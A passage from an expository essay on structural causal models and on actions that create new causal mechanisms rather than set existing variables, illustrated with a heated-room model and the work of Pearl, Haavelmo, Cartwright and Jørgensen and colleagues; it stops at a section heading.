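# Actions that create new causal mechanisms

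## Causal models and what an intervention leaves unchanged

Some actions change the state of a system, and others change how its parts depend on one another. For example, someone in a cold room can turn the heater up, which changes an existing quantity and leaves the room working as before. Or they can wire the heater to a sensor, which makes its output depend on the temperature outside for the first time. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists share a well-developed method for predicting the effects of actions like turning the heater up. It is much less clear how far the method applies to actions that create a new causal mechanism, as the wiring does.

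The method is based on causal models, which are mathematical descriptions of what depends on what in a system. They date back to the American biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), and are now used in epidemiology, econometrics, computer science and philosophy.

### The parts of a causal model

The most important kind of model here is the structural causal model, which Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) define formally in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. It has variables, each with a stated range of possible values. Each variable X that the model explains has a mechanism, a rule X = f(PA, U) that determines its value from the values of its direct causes, or "parents" (PA), and exogenous noise (U). The noise represents influences that the modeller does not list. Its value comes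 from outside the model, which specifies only its probability distribution.

The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3, if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame level equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, its doneness equals the flame level. Each equation runs one way, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect produces the model's graph.

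A heated room can be described with an even smaller model. The outdoor temperature O has a mean of 5 degrees Celsius and a standard deviation of 4. A unit that can heat or cool adds H degrees, so the indoor temperature is I = O + H. A timer sets H without regard to the weather, so H is independent of O. The graph has only two arrows, O → I and H → I.

The graph also shows which variables are independent given which others. If the noise terms are independent of one another and no chain of arrows loops back on itself, then once one knows the values of a variable's parents, only variables downstream of it can give further information about it. This is the Markov property. A cook who knows how high the flame is and whether the meat is on learns nothing more about the meat by checking the knob. Knowing a common effect, however, can make independent causes dependent. In the room, O and H are independent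 until one reads the indoor thermometer. If the room is at 20 degrees and the unit is adding 18, it must be 2 degrees outside.

Equivalently, the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability conditional on its parents. For the room, P(O, H, I) = P(O) × P(H) × P(I | O, H). This factorization is wrong if the modeller has left out a common cause. If the householder had programmed the timer after reading the weather forecast, O and H would be correlated, and the graph with two arrows would misdescribe the room.

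### Setting a variable

An intervention replaces the mechanism of a variable and leaves everything else unchanged. The standard case, the do-intervention, replaces the mechanism with a fixed value. It is written do(X = x), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, describes the operation as minimally invasive, meaning that it sets X to x and leaves all other relationships as they were.

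In the room example, do(H = 15) replaces the timer's rule with H = 15 and leaves the other two lines unchanged. O still has mean 5 and standard deviation 4, and the indoor temperature, O + H, is now O + 15. Its mean is 5 + 15 = 20. Adding a constant doesn't change the spread, so its standard deviation is 4, the same as outdoors. In terms of the factors, the intervention replaces P(H) with a distribution that puts all its weight on 15, while P(O) and P(I | O, H) stay the same. The room is now comfortable on average, but its temperature still varies with the weather, a problem that a heater wired to a sensor would solve.

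Setting H to 15 and observing it at 15 make no difference to the rest of the model, because no variable in the model causes H. For the indoor temperature, the difference is large. Suppose the timer's settings have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and that O and H both follow normal distributions. The indoor temperature then has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, since the variances add up (16 + 9 = 25). Someone who reads 20 on the indoor thermometer should raise their estimate of O from 5 to 5 + (16/25) × (20 − 15) = 8.2 degrees, because a mild day is part of the likely explanation. Someone who forces the room to 20 degrees, do(I = 20), learns nothing about the weather, so the expected value of O stays at 5. Heckman and Pinto (2022) make the general point in *Causality and Econometrics* that conditioning on a variable changes the distribution of its causes, while fixing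 the variable does not.

Confusing observation with intervention can lead to bad decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her more likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. The bananas do not cause the migraines. In this example, her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on a day when an observer sees her eat a banana. If an intervention determines whether she eats one, the chance is 0.26 either way. If Cheryl relied on the first figure, she would give up a fruit she enjoys without reducing her risk of a migraine.

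Real actions are seldom ideal interventions. *Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the conditions a process must meet to count as an intervention on X for testing whether X affects Y. The process must take over X completely and leave Y's other causes alone. Neither the process nor any of its causes may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A tenant who opens a window every time they turn up the heater violates this last condition, as does a drug trial in which merely being handed a pill makes patients feel better. Pearl treats the ideal intervention as a benchmark for such cases. If a diet lengthens life by more than its effect on cholesterol could explain, the excess must be due to the diet's side effects.

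A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with another mechanism rather than with a fixed value. For example, paying parolees a regular sum shifts their incomes, which still depend on savings, job training and family help.

*Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines) contrasts soft interventions with "hard" ones such as do(H = 15). Some writers call hard interventions "structural", as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) notes. In network economics, a structural intervention instead adds or removes links between agents.

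Definitions also differ on how much a soft intervention may change. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions* deals with changes after which a variable's existing causes still have some influence on it. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, allow any replacement of a mechanism that fits the same graph. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) also allows the new mechanism to have different parents, as long as this creates no loop. In the room model, O is not a parent of H, so wiring up the heater to make H depend on O is an intervention only under the last of these definitions.

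### What every intervention takes for granted

Both hard and soft interventions presuppose most of the model they operate on. Bongers and colleagues define a structural causal model by six items: the explained variables, the exogenous variables, the ranges of the explained variables, the ranges of the exogenous variables, the mechanisms and the noise distribution. A do-intervention changes only the mechanisms of the variables it targets and leaves the other five items unchanged. It can therefore remove arrows from the graph but never add one.

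The list of variables is the most basic of these presuppositions. Lorenz and Tull (2023) set out to formalise interventions in full generality in *Causal models in string diagrams*, but they note that the framework takes the relevant variables as given and does not explain how to find them. A model can fix the range of each variable just as rigidly. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* covers both hard and soft interventions, but it does not allow a soft intervention to give a variable a value that was impossible beforehand. If the modeller of the room has given H a range that stops at 25, do(H = 40) is not defined in the model, even if the householder could easily buy a bigger heater.

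An intervention is also supposed to leave unchanged the mechanisms it does not target and the unstated conditions on which all the mechanisms depend. The grill, for example, needs oxygen, which is not among its variables. Anyone who uses the equations assumes that there is enough oxygen for them to hold. An action that used up the oxygen would make the equation for the flame false without changing how any of the equations are written.

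Using a causal model also requires an assumption from outside the model about which action corresponds to which intervention, because interventions are mathematical operations and actions happen in the world. Jørgensen and colleagues call the rule for matching the two an interpretation, and they show how easily it becomes circular. In a dialogue they invent, Sofia is sure that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that brings B to 5 and finds that A is now 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his experiment only when he returns with a result in which A has not changed.

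By then her prediction cannot fail, because it would also have come true if B had been the cause of A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove more generally that if people use the model's own definition of an intervention to decide which actions count as one, every model that fits the passive observations will pass every experimental test. The statement that all the other mechanisms stayed the same therefore has content only if something other than the predicted result can show it to be false. They suggest that in practice experimental protocols and background knowledge provide much of this independent check, usually without anyone stating it explicitly.

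### Invariance

Long before the do-notation existed, economists considered which mechanisms an intervention leaves unchanged. Ragnar Frisch, in a 1938 memorandum, and his student Trygve Haavelmo used the word "autonomy", also called invariance, to mean that a relation continues to hold when other things in the system change. In Heckman and Pinto's simplest example, Y = α + βX, this means that α and β stay the same when X changes.

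Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explains the idea with the example of a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would give an accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and a driver could manage with that relation alone. But the relation doesn't explain how the car works inside, and it may stop holding as soon as any working part changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction, by contrast, describe how some parts of the car behave regardless of what happens in the other parts.

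Even so, a claim that a mechanism is invariant has to specify which actions it is invariant under. Haavelmo calls autonomy "a highly relative concept". He imagines the class of all structures that might describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. A relation is autonomous with respect to the structures in which it holds, and the larger that subclass, the greater its autonomy. The equation I = O + H still holds if someone reprograms the timer or the weather changes, but not if someone leaves a door open, which might let half the heat escape and make the indoor temperature O + 0.5H.

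Relations that a modeller derives by combining others, which Haavelmo calls confluent, are especially likely to fail when someone intervenes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability gives the example of two equations, Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the first into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X plus noise, which fits observations of the undisturbed system exactly as well as the original pair does. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, Z rises by 7 for each unit of X as long as nobody interferes with Y. If someone fixes Y at a constant value, the first equation no longer applies but the second still does, so Z rises by only 1 for each unit of X.

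Haavelmo distinguishes the autonomy of a relation, which concerns hypothetical changes in structure, from its observed persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur. A relation can hold for decades because nobody has yet done the thing that would break it, so a long record of good fit is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks. Haavelmo also thought that logic could not distinguish autonomous relations from derived ones. He called identifying them an art that required intuition and factual knowledge of the phenomena.

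## What it means for an action to create a mechanism

Haavelmo was concerned with relations that stop holding when the structure around them changes. A change in structure can also create a relation, as when the householder wires the heater to an outdoor sensor.

An exact definition of such actions needs a test for whether one variable depends directly on another. In *Causal Abstraction*, Y is a parent of X if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, two different values of Y would give X two different values. For example, the igniter of a gas grill is a parent of the flame because pressing it lights the grill when the gas is on, even though pressing it does nothing when the gas is off.

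Now take a model M that correctly describes a system before an action, and a model M′ that correctly describes it afterwards, using the same variables plus any that the modeller has to add. The action creates a mechanism relative to M if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Some variable X has a parent in M′ that M also lists, but not as a parent of X.
2. M′ needs a variable for a quantity that did not exist before the action, and this variable affects, or depends on, one of the variables in M.
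3. Some variable in M can take a value in M′ that it could not take before.

The addition must also be new to the system, not only to the model. Before the action, nobody could have produced it just by setting an existing part of the system, such as a switch, to a value it could already take.

The definition refers to a model because almost any act of building looks like an ordinary change of values if the description is detailed enough. A model that listed the position of every piece of wire in the house would represent the householder's work on the heater as changes in those positions.

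### Five kinds of action

The heated room can illustrate five kinds of action. Suppose that the original unit can add at most 25 degrees.

| Kind of action | Example | Change in the model | Does it create a mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a value | Fixing the unit's output at 15 degrees | H = 15 replaces the timer's rule | No |
| Altering an existing mechanism | Leaving a door open | I = O + 0.5H replaces I = O + H | No, but borderline |
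| Linking independent variables | Wiring the unit to an outdoor sensor | H = 20 − O replaces the timer's rule | Yes |
| Adding a variable | Installing a wood stove | A new variable S appears, and I = O + H + S | Yes |
| Extending a range | Buying a bigger unit | H can reach 40 instead of 25 | Yes |

With the sensor, the indoor temperature is O + (20 − O) = 20 degrees whatever the weather, as long as the heating needed is within the unit's range. Fixing H at 15 gives 20 degrees only on average. If the outdoor temperature is below −5, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time if it is normally distributed, the room needs more than the 25 degrees of heating the unit can supply, and it will be colder than 20 degrees unless the householder buys a bigger unit.

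Altering an existing mechanism is a borderline case because opening the door gives the indoor temperature a new rule, which some people would call a new mechanism. But O and H are still parents of I, and the variables and their ranges are the same. The change fits the original graph, so Jørgensen and colleagues would accept it as an ordinary intervention.

The distinction between creating a mechanism and altering one is sharp in principle, but cases on either side of it may hardly differ in practice. Suppose the timer runs slightly slow in warm weather, so that H already falls by 0.001 degrees for each extra degree outdoors. Then O is already a parent of H, and wiring up the sensor only alters an existing mechanism, even though it makes the effect a thousand times larger. If the original effect were exactly zero, the same wiring would create a mechanism. A modeller will usually get the more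 useful answer by treating such a small effect as zero.

Wiring up the sensor creates a mechanism and is also a soft intervention, at least in the broadest sense. *Causal Abstraction* defines a more general operation, the "interventional", which derives the new mechanism from the old one, for example by halving the output the timer would have produced. But neither operation can represent the stove or the bigger unit.

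### Steel, Dretske and Cartwright

Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions for other purposes. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel wrote about "structure-altering interventions" in a 2006 article and in chapter 8 of his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. The book is about extrapolating causal findings from one population, such as laboratory rats or the participants in a pilot study, to another. Reviewing the book in *Comparative process tracing*, Russo (2009) describes structure-altering interventions as ones that change the causal structure itself, and connects them with the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people change their decision rules when policy changes.

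Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* quotes at length an example that Steel takes from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first almost everyone was better off. But the first crop had to be harvested quickly enough to plant the second, and landowners found that renting combine harvesters suited this better than hiring labourers. The land-poor earned less in wages. Landowners also had less reason to keep providing the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies they had used to secure labour for future harvests.

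The irrigation project created a mechanism under the definition above because it extended the range of possible values for the number of crops per year. The changes that followed were partly creation, since machine rental entered the village economy, and partly destruction, since landowners came to depend less on their poorer neighbours. Steel's term covers both, so it is broader than "mechanism-creating".

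In Steel's account, changes of this kind are an obstacle to predicting the effects of policy. A master's thesis by den Ottolander contrasts this with the approach of Francesco Guala, who has written on the methodology of experimental economics. Guala is interested in policymakers who set out to design a new mechanism. They draw on theory, experiments and local knowledge, and they want to change the structure.

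Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, from his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), concerns explanation. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause because it sets the process off. The structuring cause explains why the drop turns on the furnace rather than opening the garage door. *Why things happen* (2013) quotes Dretske as applying the term "structuring cause" both to the background conditions that make the process possible, such as the thermostat's wiring, and to the earlier event that produced those conditions, such as the electrician's work. Of these two, only the electrician's work is an action, so only it could be a mechanism-creating action.

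Whether a cause is triggering or structuring depends on which effect is being considered. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that the electrician's movements are the triggering cause of the thermostat's being connected to the heater. They are a structuring cause only in relation to the later process. Similarly, the same work can create a mechanism relative to a model of the room but only set values relative to a model of the wires.

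Dretske wanted to use the distinction to show how beliefs and desires can explain behaviour even if events in the brain trigger every movement. Roughly, he held that an inner state comes to control a movement because of what it indicated about the world during learning, and that this history is a structuring cause. Ludwig objects that we would still explain someone's behaviour by their reasons even if we were convinced they had existed for only five minutes and had no such history. This is a serious objection to Dretske's theory of mind, but the distinction still applies to thermostats.

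In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that laws of nature hold only where a suitable arrangement produces them. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine. Its components have stable capacities and are arranged in a fixed enough way, and they produce regular behaviour when they operate repeatedly in a stable enough environment.

Her example is Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. The components are the sun, of mass M, and a planet, of mass m, at a distance r. Each has the capacity to attract the other with a force of GmM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. The arrangement also needs shielding, which here means that no other massive body is near enough to disturb the pair. Adding other planets creates a different machine, in which the orbits typically deviate from perfect ellipses,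 although the capacity for attraction stays the same.

On this view, creating mechanisms is not unusual, since even I = O + H holds only because the walls, the air and the unit are arranged in a certain way. On Cartwright's account, components can also keep their known capacities when people reassemble them into new machines that produce different laws.

The three ideas do not always apply to the same cases. Cutting the thermostat's wire alters a structure in Steel's sense but does not build a nomological machine in Cartwright's sense. The solar system is a nomological machine, although nobody intervened to make it. Laying a fuse to a single firework is a structuring cause of the explosion, but the fuse is not a nomological machine, because such a machine has to operate repeatedly and the fuse works only once. Under the definition above, laying the fuse creates a mechanism, because the explosion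 now depends on whether anyone lights the other end.

The meaning of "mechanism" also varies. Steel uses the word for a whole causal structure, such as a group of interacting people who produce a regularity in the economy, whereas in a causal model it means the rule that determines a single variable.

The phrase "structural intervention" is even more confusing, because it has two nearly opposite meanings. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, use it for the ordinary interventions of structural causal models, which leave all untargeted mechanisms unchanged. They ask what could justify a decision maker in treating a real action as one of these. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* uses it for changes to the structure itself. In a model of mortgage lending, it compares moving the threshold at which an algorithm approves loans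 with changing the parameters that govern the loans' later effects. Changing a parameter alters an existing mechanism, whereas adding a link between two agents, as in network economics, creates a new one.

### New mechanisms and omitted ones

If an action has an effect that the model did not predict, the action may have created a mechanism, or the model may already have been wrong. Trott similarly distinguishes two sources of unintended consequences. People may misunderstand a system and adjust the wrong part of it, or they may understand it correctly and then change it in a way that makes their understanding out of date.

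Suppose a health authority's model has no arrow from a drug to liver disease. A regulator approves the drug for wider use, and later 5 per cent of people who take it have the disease, compared with 2 per cent of similar people who do not take it. The drug was just as harmful before the approval, but the modellers had not discovered this side effect.

Suppose a model of a town has no arrow from living east of a certain field to lung disease. Then a company builds a factory on the field, and later 5 per cent of the people living east of it have lung disease, compared with 2 per cent of similar people elsewhere. The model was correct until the factory opened.

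The two sets of figures are identical, and more data from after the action, however much, would not necessarily distinguish the cases. Let Y be the disease, X the exposure and U the noise. If the modeller omitted an old mechanism, Y = f(X, U) held throughout. If the mechanism is new, Y = g(U) held before the action and Y = f(X, U) has held since. Both histories end with the same equation, so they imply the same distribution of later data. Russo raises the related difficulty for Steel that different mechanisms can produce the same probability distribution.

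Data from before the action can be used to tell the histories apart, as long as the exposure varied at the time. If an early trial gave the drug to 3,000 patients and a placebo to another 3,000, one would expect about 150 cases of liver disease in the first group and 60 in the second, too large a difference to be chance. With only 100 patients in each group, the expected numbers would be about 5 and 2, a difference that could easily be chance, so a small trial might well miss the side effect. In the factory example, records of people who lived east of the field before the company built on it should show a rate of 2 per cent, the same as in the rest of the town.

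The discovery of Neptune shows how earlier data can reveal a part omitted from the description of a mechanism. Uranus departed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's principles, which led them to suspect another planet. Cartwright takes the irregularity as evidence that they had misdescribed the particular circumstances of the planetary machine. Neptune had been pulling on Uranus all along. If it had only just arrived, the older observations would have fitted the calculations made without it.

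Earlier data cannot settle every case. If nobody had taken the drug before its approval, there would be no patient records to check, although tests on liver cells might still reveal the danger. Two routes can also hide a dependence by cancelling out, as when a drug raises blood pressure in one way and lowers it equally in another.

Experiments do not always avoid the problem. Russo (2010), in *Correlational data, causal hypotheses, and validity*, notes that in social settings, the intervention meant to test a causal relation may change the whole structure. For example, employees who learn that researchers are studying the effect of a bonus might start to coordinate their work in new ways, and the experiment would then detect a dependence that it had created.

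The circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues describe is a danger here too. If a modeller could explain away every failed prediction by saying that the action created a mechanism, no result would count against the original model. Evidence that a mechanism is new therefore has to come from something other than the failed prediction, such as old medical records or seeing that a factory now stands on the field.

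### Hard cases

Switching on a machine that already exists does not create a mechanism. Suppose a previous owner connected the heater to an outdoor sensor but left the sensor switched off. If the model includes the switch's position, O is already a parent of H, because the heater's output depends on the outdoor temperature when the switch is on, and flicking the switch only sets a value. If the model leaves out the switch and the sensor, it has omitted something the house already contained, as the health authority's model omitted the side effect.

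Whether repairing a broken machine creates a mechanism depends on the model. If a mouse has chewed through the sensor's wire, no position of the switch will make the heater respond to the weather. Relative to a model of the house in that state, mending the wire creates a mechanism. But a model covering many years of breakdowns and repairs might include a variable for whether the wire is intact, and in that model the repair only sets the variable's value. Both descriptions are legitimate. The effects of a repair are still easier to predict than those of an invention, because there may be records of how the machine behaved before it broke.

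Signing a contract under existing law can count either as creating a mechanism or as setting a variable in an existing one. A tenant who signs a standard lease makes their monthly payments depend on whether they occupy the flat. But the law already attached those consequences to signing, so a model of the law would contain the dependence and treat the signature as a value to set, much like switching on the sensor.

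But people can also write their own terms. A farmer and an insurer might agree that the insurer will pay £1,000 for every 10 millimetres that July's rainfall falls below 50. The law makes their agreement binding, but the payments depend on the rainfall only because the farmer and insurer chose to link them. Relative to a model of the farmer's income, they have created a mechanism. A model of contract law that already covered every agreement anyone might sign would need a separate value for every possible text, and no one could list them all.

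Destroying a mechanism does not by itself create one. Cutting the sensor's wire only removes a dependence, and do-interventions can already remove arrows. If the unit defaults to an output of 10 degrees when it receives no signal, cutting the wire has the same effect as do(H = 10).

Destroying a mechanism can still lead people to create a new one. Once the sensor no longer works, the householder might start turning the unit up whenever the room feels cold. The indoor temperature would then affect H for the first time, while H would still affect the indoor temperature. The model would need a new arrow from I to H, which would create a loop in its graph.

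## Whether setting existing variables can reproduce a new mechanism

The fact that a do-intervention never adds arrows to a model's graph suggests an argument that setting the variables already in a model cannot reproduce the effect of an action that creates a mechanism:

1. An intervention keeps the model's variables and their ranges. It replaces the mechanisms of the variables it targets without giving them new parents, and it leaves every other mechanism as it was.
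2. A mechanism-creating action leaves the system with a dependence, a variable or a possible value that the model does not contain.
3. An intervention represents an action only if it gives the modelled variables the same joint distribution as the action does.
4. Therefore, no intervention in the model represents a mechanism-creating action.

The argument has a gap, because the third premise concerns distributions, and a new dependence can leave a distribution unchanged. In the heated room, the timer's settings are spread symmetrically around 10 degrees. Suppose the householder wires the unit to an outdoor sensor so that, whenever it is warmer than 5 degrees outside, the unit mirrors the timer's setting around 10, turning 13 into 7 and 8 into 12. The outdoor temperature O now affects the unit's output H, so O has become a parent of H. But the mirrored settings have the same distribution as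 the originals, so the joint distribution of O, H and the indoor temperature I is unchanged, and the old model still describes the room perfectly by the standard of the third premise.

The conclusion therefore holds only for new mechanisms that change the distribution of the modelled variables. Most do, since people seldom build devices with no measurable effect. But a proof requires identifying a statistic that the action changes in a way no intervention could.

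### The controller

The variance of the indoor temperature is such a statistic for the controller that sets H = 20 − O. If we ignore the rare days that are too cold for the unit, the controller keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the variance is zero.

Now consider everything the householder could do to H without making it depend on O. They could fix it at one value, choose it at random or draw it from any distribution they liked. In every case H is independent of O, so the variances add up:

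Var(I) = Var(O) + Var(H) = 16 + Var(H) ≥ 16

The minimum of 16 occurs when the output is fixed, as in do(H = 15). No intervention of this kind can reduce the standard deviation of the indoor temperature below 4 degrees, but the controller reduces it to zero.

Interventions on other variables need a separate check. For example, do(I = 20), like the controller, keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees every day, so it would represent the controller if only the indoor temperature mattered. But under do(I = 20) the unit still follows its timer, and its mean output is 10 degrees instead of the 15 it has under the controller. A householder who used do(I = 20) to budget for fuel would underestimate the heating by a third.

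None of these interventions can reproduce the covariance of O and H under the controller. Neither variable has a parent in the original graph, so they remain independent, with zero covariance, after any intervention that keeps to that graph and has independent noise. With the controller, H falls by one degree for each degree that O rises, so their covariance is −16.

On any single day, however, setting H can do whatever the controller does. If it is 3 degrees outside, do(H = 17) brings the room to 20. A householder who read the outdoor thermometer every morning and set the dial accordingly would produce the same joint distribution as the controller. But the householder would be following a rule that depends on O, and no single setting of H is equivalent to that rule.

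### Allowing the new rule to depend on the weather

One objection is that a soft intervention can replace the timer's rule with H = 20 − O, at least under the broadest definition, which lets a variable gain new parents if they create no loop. Lorenz and Tull's general treatment also goes beyond do-interventions to include conditional interventions, which set a variable according to the values of others. Combining the new rule for H with the old distribution of O and the old equation I = O + H gives the correct joint distribution.

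This objection is correct. If interventions can add parents, the argument's first premise is false, and its conclusion applies only to do-interventions and to soft interventions that add no parents.

But accepting the objection does not make the original model any better at predicting what the controller will do. The model does not imply that the new rule will be H = 20 − O. If the sensor hangs on a sunny wall and reads two degrees too high, the rule will be H = 18 − O and the room will be at 18 degrees. Both rules are valid soft interventions, and choosing between them requires knowledge of the sensor. The weather and the physics of the room have not changed, so once somebody supplies the rule, we can use the original model to work out that the indoor temperature will stop varying.

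Even the broad definition excludes the most common kind of heating controller, a thermostat that measures the indoor temperature. H affects I, so a new arrow from I to H would create a loop. A modeller can avoid the loop by switching to a different model, with separate variables for the temperature at successive times.

A missing variable is a harder problem. Suppose the householder installs a wood stove that adds 4 degrees when lit, and lights it on a random half of days. A soft intervention on I can imitate the stove by adding noise that is either 0 or 4 degrees with equal probability. This raises the mean indoor temperature by 2 degrees and gives the right joint distribution for O, H and I. However, the model still has no variable for whether the stove is lit, so it cannot be used to predict how warm the room will be if someone lights the stove tonight, or how cold it will be if the household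 runs out of wood. The householder now controls something that the model treats as random variation. Allowing the intervention to add parents does not help, because a parent has to be one of the model's existing variables.

### Finding a match afterwards

The stove example shows that an intervention can match an action's distribution without representing the action in any useful sense. Jørgensen and colleagues make this point more generally. They describe the world as a set of actions, each leading to a distribution of data, without assuming that a causal model generates the data. They say that a model "emulates" the actions if, for each action, some intervention in the model gives the same distribution.

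Under mild technical conditions, it is always possible to find such a model. The modeller starts with a complete graph, which has an arrow between every pair of variables but no loops. For the room, this could be O → H, O → I and H → I. If P′ is the joint distribution after some action, the rules of probability guarantee that

P′(O, H, I) = P′(O) × P′(H | O) × P′(I | O, H)

The modeller then replaces the mechanisms of the three variables with these three factors, and this intervention produces P′. The method works for any action that changes the distribution, whether or not it creates a mechanism.

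But the modeller can construct the matching intervention only after learning P′, the result of the action. If the electrician had crossed the wires and made H rise with O, the modeller could have found a match just as easily. The claim that some intervention matches the action is therefore compatible with every possible outcome and predicts none of them. The direction of the arrows also makes no difference, since a complete graph in which the indoor temperature causes the weather would match the same data.

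A match also doesn't determine what will happen when someone acts again. The outdoor controller and a thermostat that holds the room at exactly 20 degrees both result in H = 20 − O and I = 20, so the same intervention matches both. If the householder then lights a stove that adds 3 degrees, the room with the outdoor controller warms to 23 degrees, because the stove doesn't affect the outdoor sensor. The thermostat would instead turn the unit down by 3 degrees and keep the room at 20.

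### Which actions count as interventions

To make a prediction, the modeller has to choose an interpretation in advance. This rule assigns each action to one or more interventions, or to none. Jørgensen and colleagues propose four properties for it that all look reasonable:

- D1: If an action has the result that the model gives for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- D2: An action does not count as two interventions for which the model gives different results.
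- D3: Whether an action counts as a particular intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
- D4: If an action produces a dependence that the graph rules out, it does not count as an intervention.

They prove that if an action changes the distribution, any rule with all four properties is circular in the same way as Sofia's rule, which accepted only results that matched her prediction.

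Suppose such a rule counts an action as the intervention d. By D4, the distribution after the action fits the graph. Some intervention b must then give exactly this distribution, even if b has to replace every mechanism in the model. If the modeller adds b to the interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, b and d must give the same distribution. So the model's prediction for d matches the distribution after the action exactly, and it could not have been wrong.

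D4 bears most directly on new mechanisms. It turns the conclusion about the controller into a rule that installing it does not count as an intervention, because the controller makes H depend on O. The model then makes no prediction about the controller, so the controller cannot prove it wrong. This is a sensible way to limit what a model claims, and a violation of D4 could also serve as a warning that the model no longer applies. But the warning would be incomplete, because D4 does not exclude the stove if the householder lights it at random. O and H are then still independent, and the graph rules out no other dependence.

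Dropping D4 lets some new mechanisms count as evidence against a model. Suppose the rule depends only on the distribution of each variable given its parents in the graph. With the controller, O has the same distribution as before, I is still O + H, and H has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4. Under this rule, the controller therefore counts as an intervention that draws H at random from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The model then predicts an indoor temperature with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 5.7, the square root of 16 + 16. The indoor temperature is actually constant, so the prediction fails.

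Jørgensen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an action makes a variable Y depend on Z for the first time. If one looks only at Y and its old parent X, the action looks like an ordinary soft intervention. The failure appears only in the relation between Y and Z, which are independent in the model.

However, dropping D4 makes no difference for a complete graph, because such a graph rules out no dependences and so nothing can violate D4. If the rule has the other three properties, every complete model that fits the passive observations still passes every test.

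The other four non-circular rules they construct all retain D4, so none would count the controller as an intervention in the original model. One recognises only interventions that make each target independent of its parents. Another leads to wrong predictions if an action changes several mechanisms at once. A third avoids some of these failures by considering only the simplest action that would carry out each intervention. The fourth serves mainly to show that D3 does not follow from the other properties.

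With a non-circular rule, a model can fail a test, but the failure need not be due to a new mechanism. One of their examples, with deliberately simplified numbers, uses total cholesterol to predict a heart disease score. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. Each unit of LDL raises the score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. In passive data the two effects partly offset each other, so a model with only total cholesterol predicts a rise of 0.5 per unit. If an action then raises LDL alone by 1, total cholesterol also rises by 1, but the score rises by 2. The action created no new mechanism. The prediction failed because different changes in LDL and HDL can raise total cholesterol by one unit, and they affect the score differently.

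### Defining causes by what people can do

In *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024) start with a set of elementary actions and use them to define the causal structure, rather than starting with a causal model and asking which actions are interventions.

For two variables, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes the distribution of X while preserving P(Y | X), or changes P(Y | X) while preserving the distribution of X. For example, a child places a ball at some point X on a sloping track, and a device then measures its speed Y. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes X but not the speed from a given starting point. Moving the device changes the measured speed but not where the child puts the ball. Changing the distribution of speeds while preserving P(X | Y) would take two carefully matched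 changes, so the position causes the speed.

With more variables, a graph is valid if it fits the original data and the elementary actions fall into groups, one for each variable, each changing only that variable's mechanism.

People can therefore change the causal structure by making a new action available. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider a customer who can pay money into or out of a current account and transfer money between that account and a savings account. A transfer changes the savings balance but not the total, while a payment changes the total but not the savings balance. By their definition, the savings balance causes the current balance. If payments went into and out of the savings account instead, the current balance would cause the savings balance. If the bank allowed both kinds of payment as well as transfers, neither direction would satisfy the definition. So a bank that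 introduces a new kind of payment invalidates the old causal graph before any customer has used it.

This is a natural way to think about creating mechanisms, but it does not straightforwardly cover the controller. Janzing and Garrido Mejia assume that people outside the system carry out the actions and that the state of the system does not influence them. A controller that responds to the weather breaks this assumption. Without the assumption, the controller would count as an ordinary action on H under their definition, because it changes the distribution of H but not the distribution of O or the equation for I. Applying the rule without D4 leads to the same mistake.

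They do explain what to do when other variables control the elementary actions. Each controlling variable becomes an additional parent of the variable that the actions affect, provided this creates no loop. So if the sensor's reading controls the unit, the reading becomes a parent of H. This gives the right graph for the controller, but only after someone adds the sensor to the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues object that the definition requires at least one elementary action for every variable. A model of a treatment and its outcome can predict the treatment's effect even if it includes a common cause that nobody can change. Likewise, the householder cannot change the weather, so the room's graph would not be valid under the definition, even though it can predict the effects of turning the heater up.

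Janzing and Garrido Mejia also leave open what makes an action elementary. Their definition does not determine whether wiring up a sensor is one elementary action or a long series of them, and the answer affects which graph is valid.

### New links in a network

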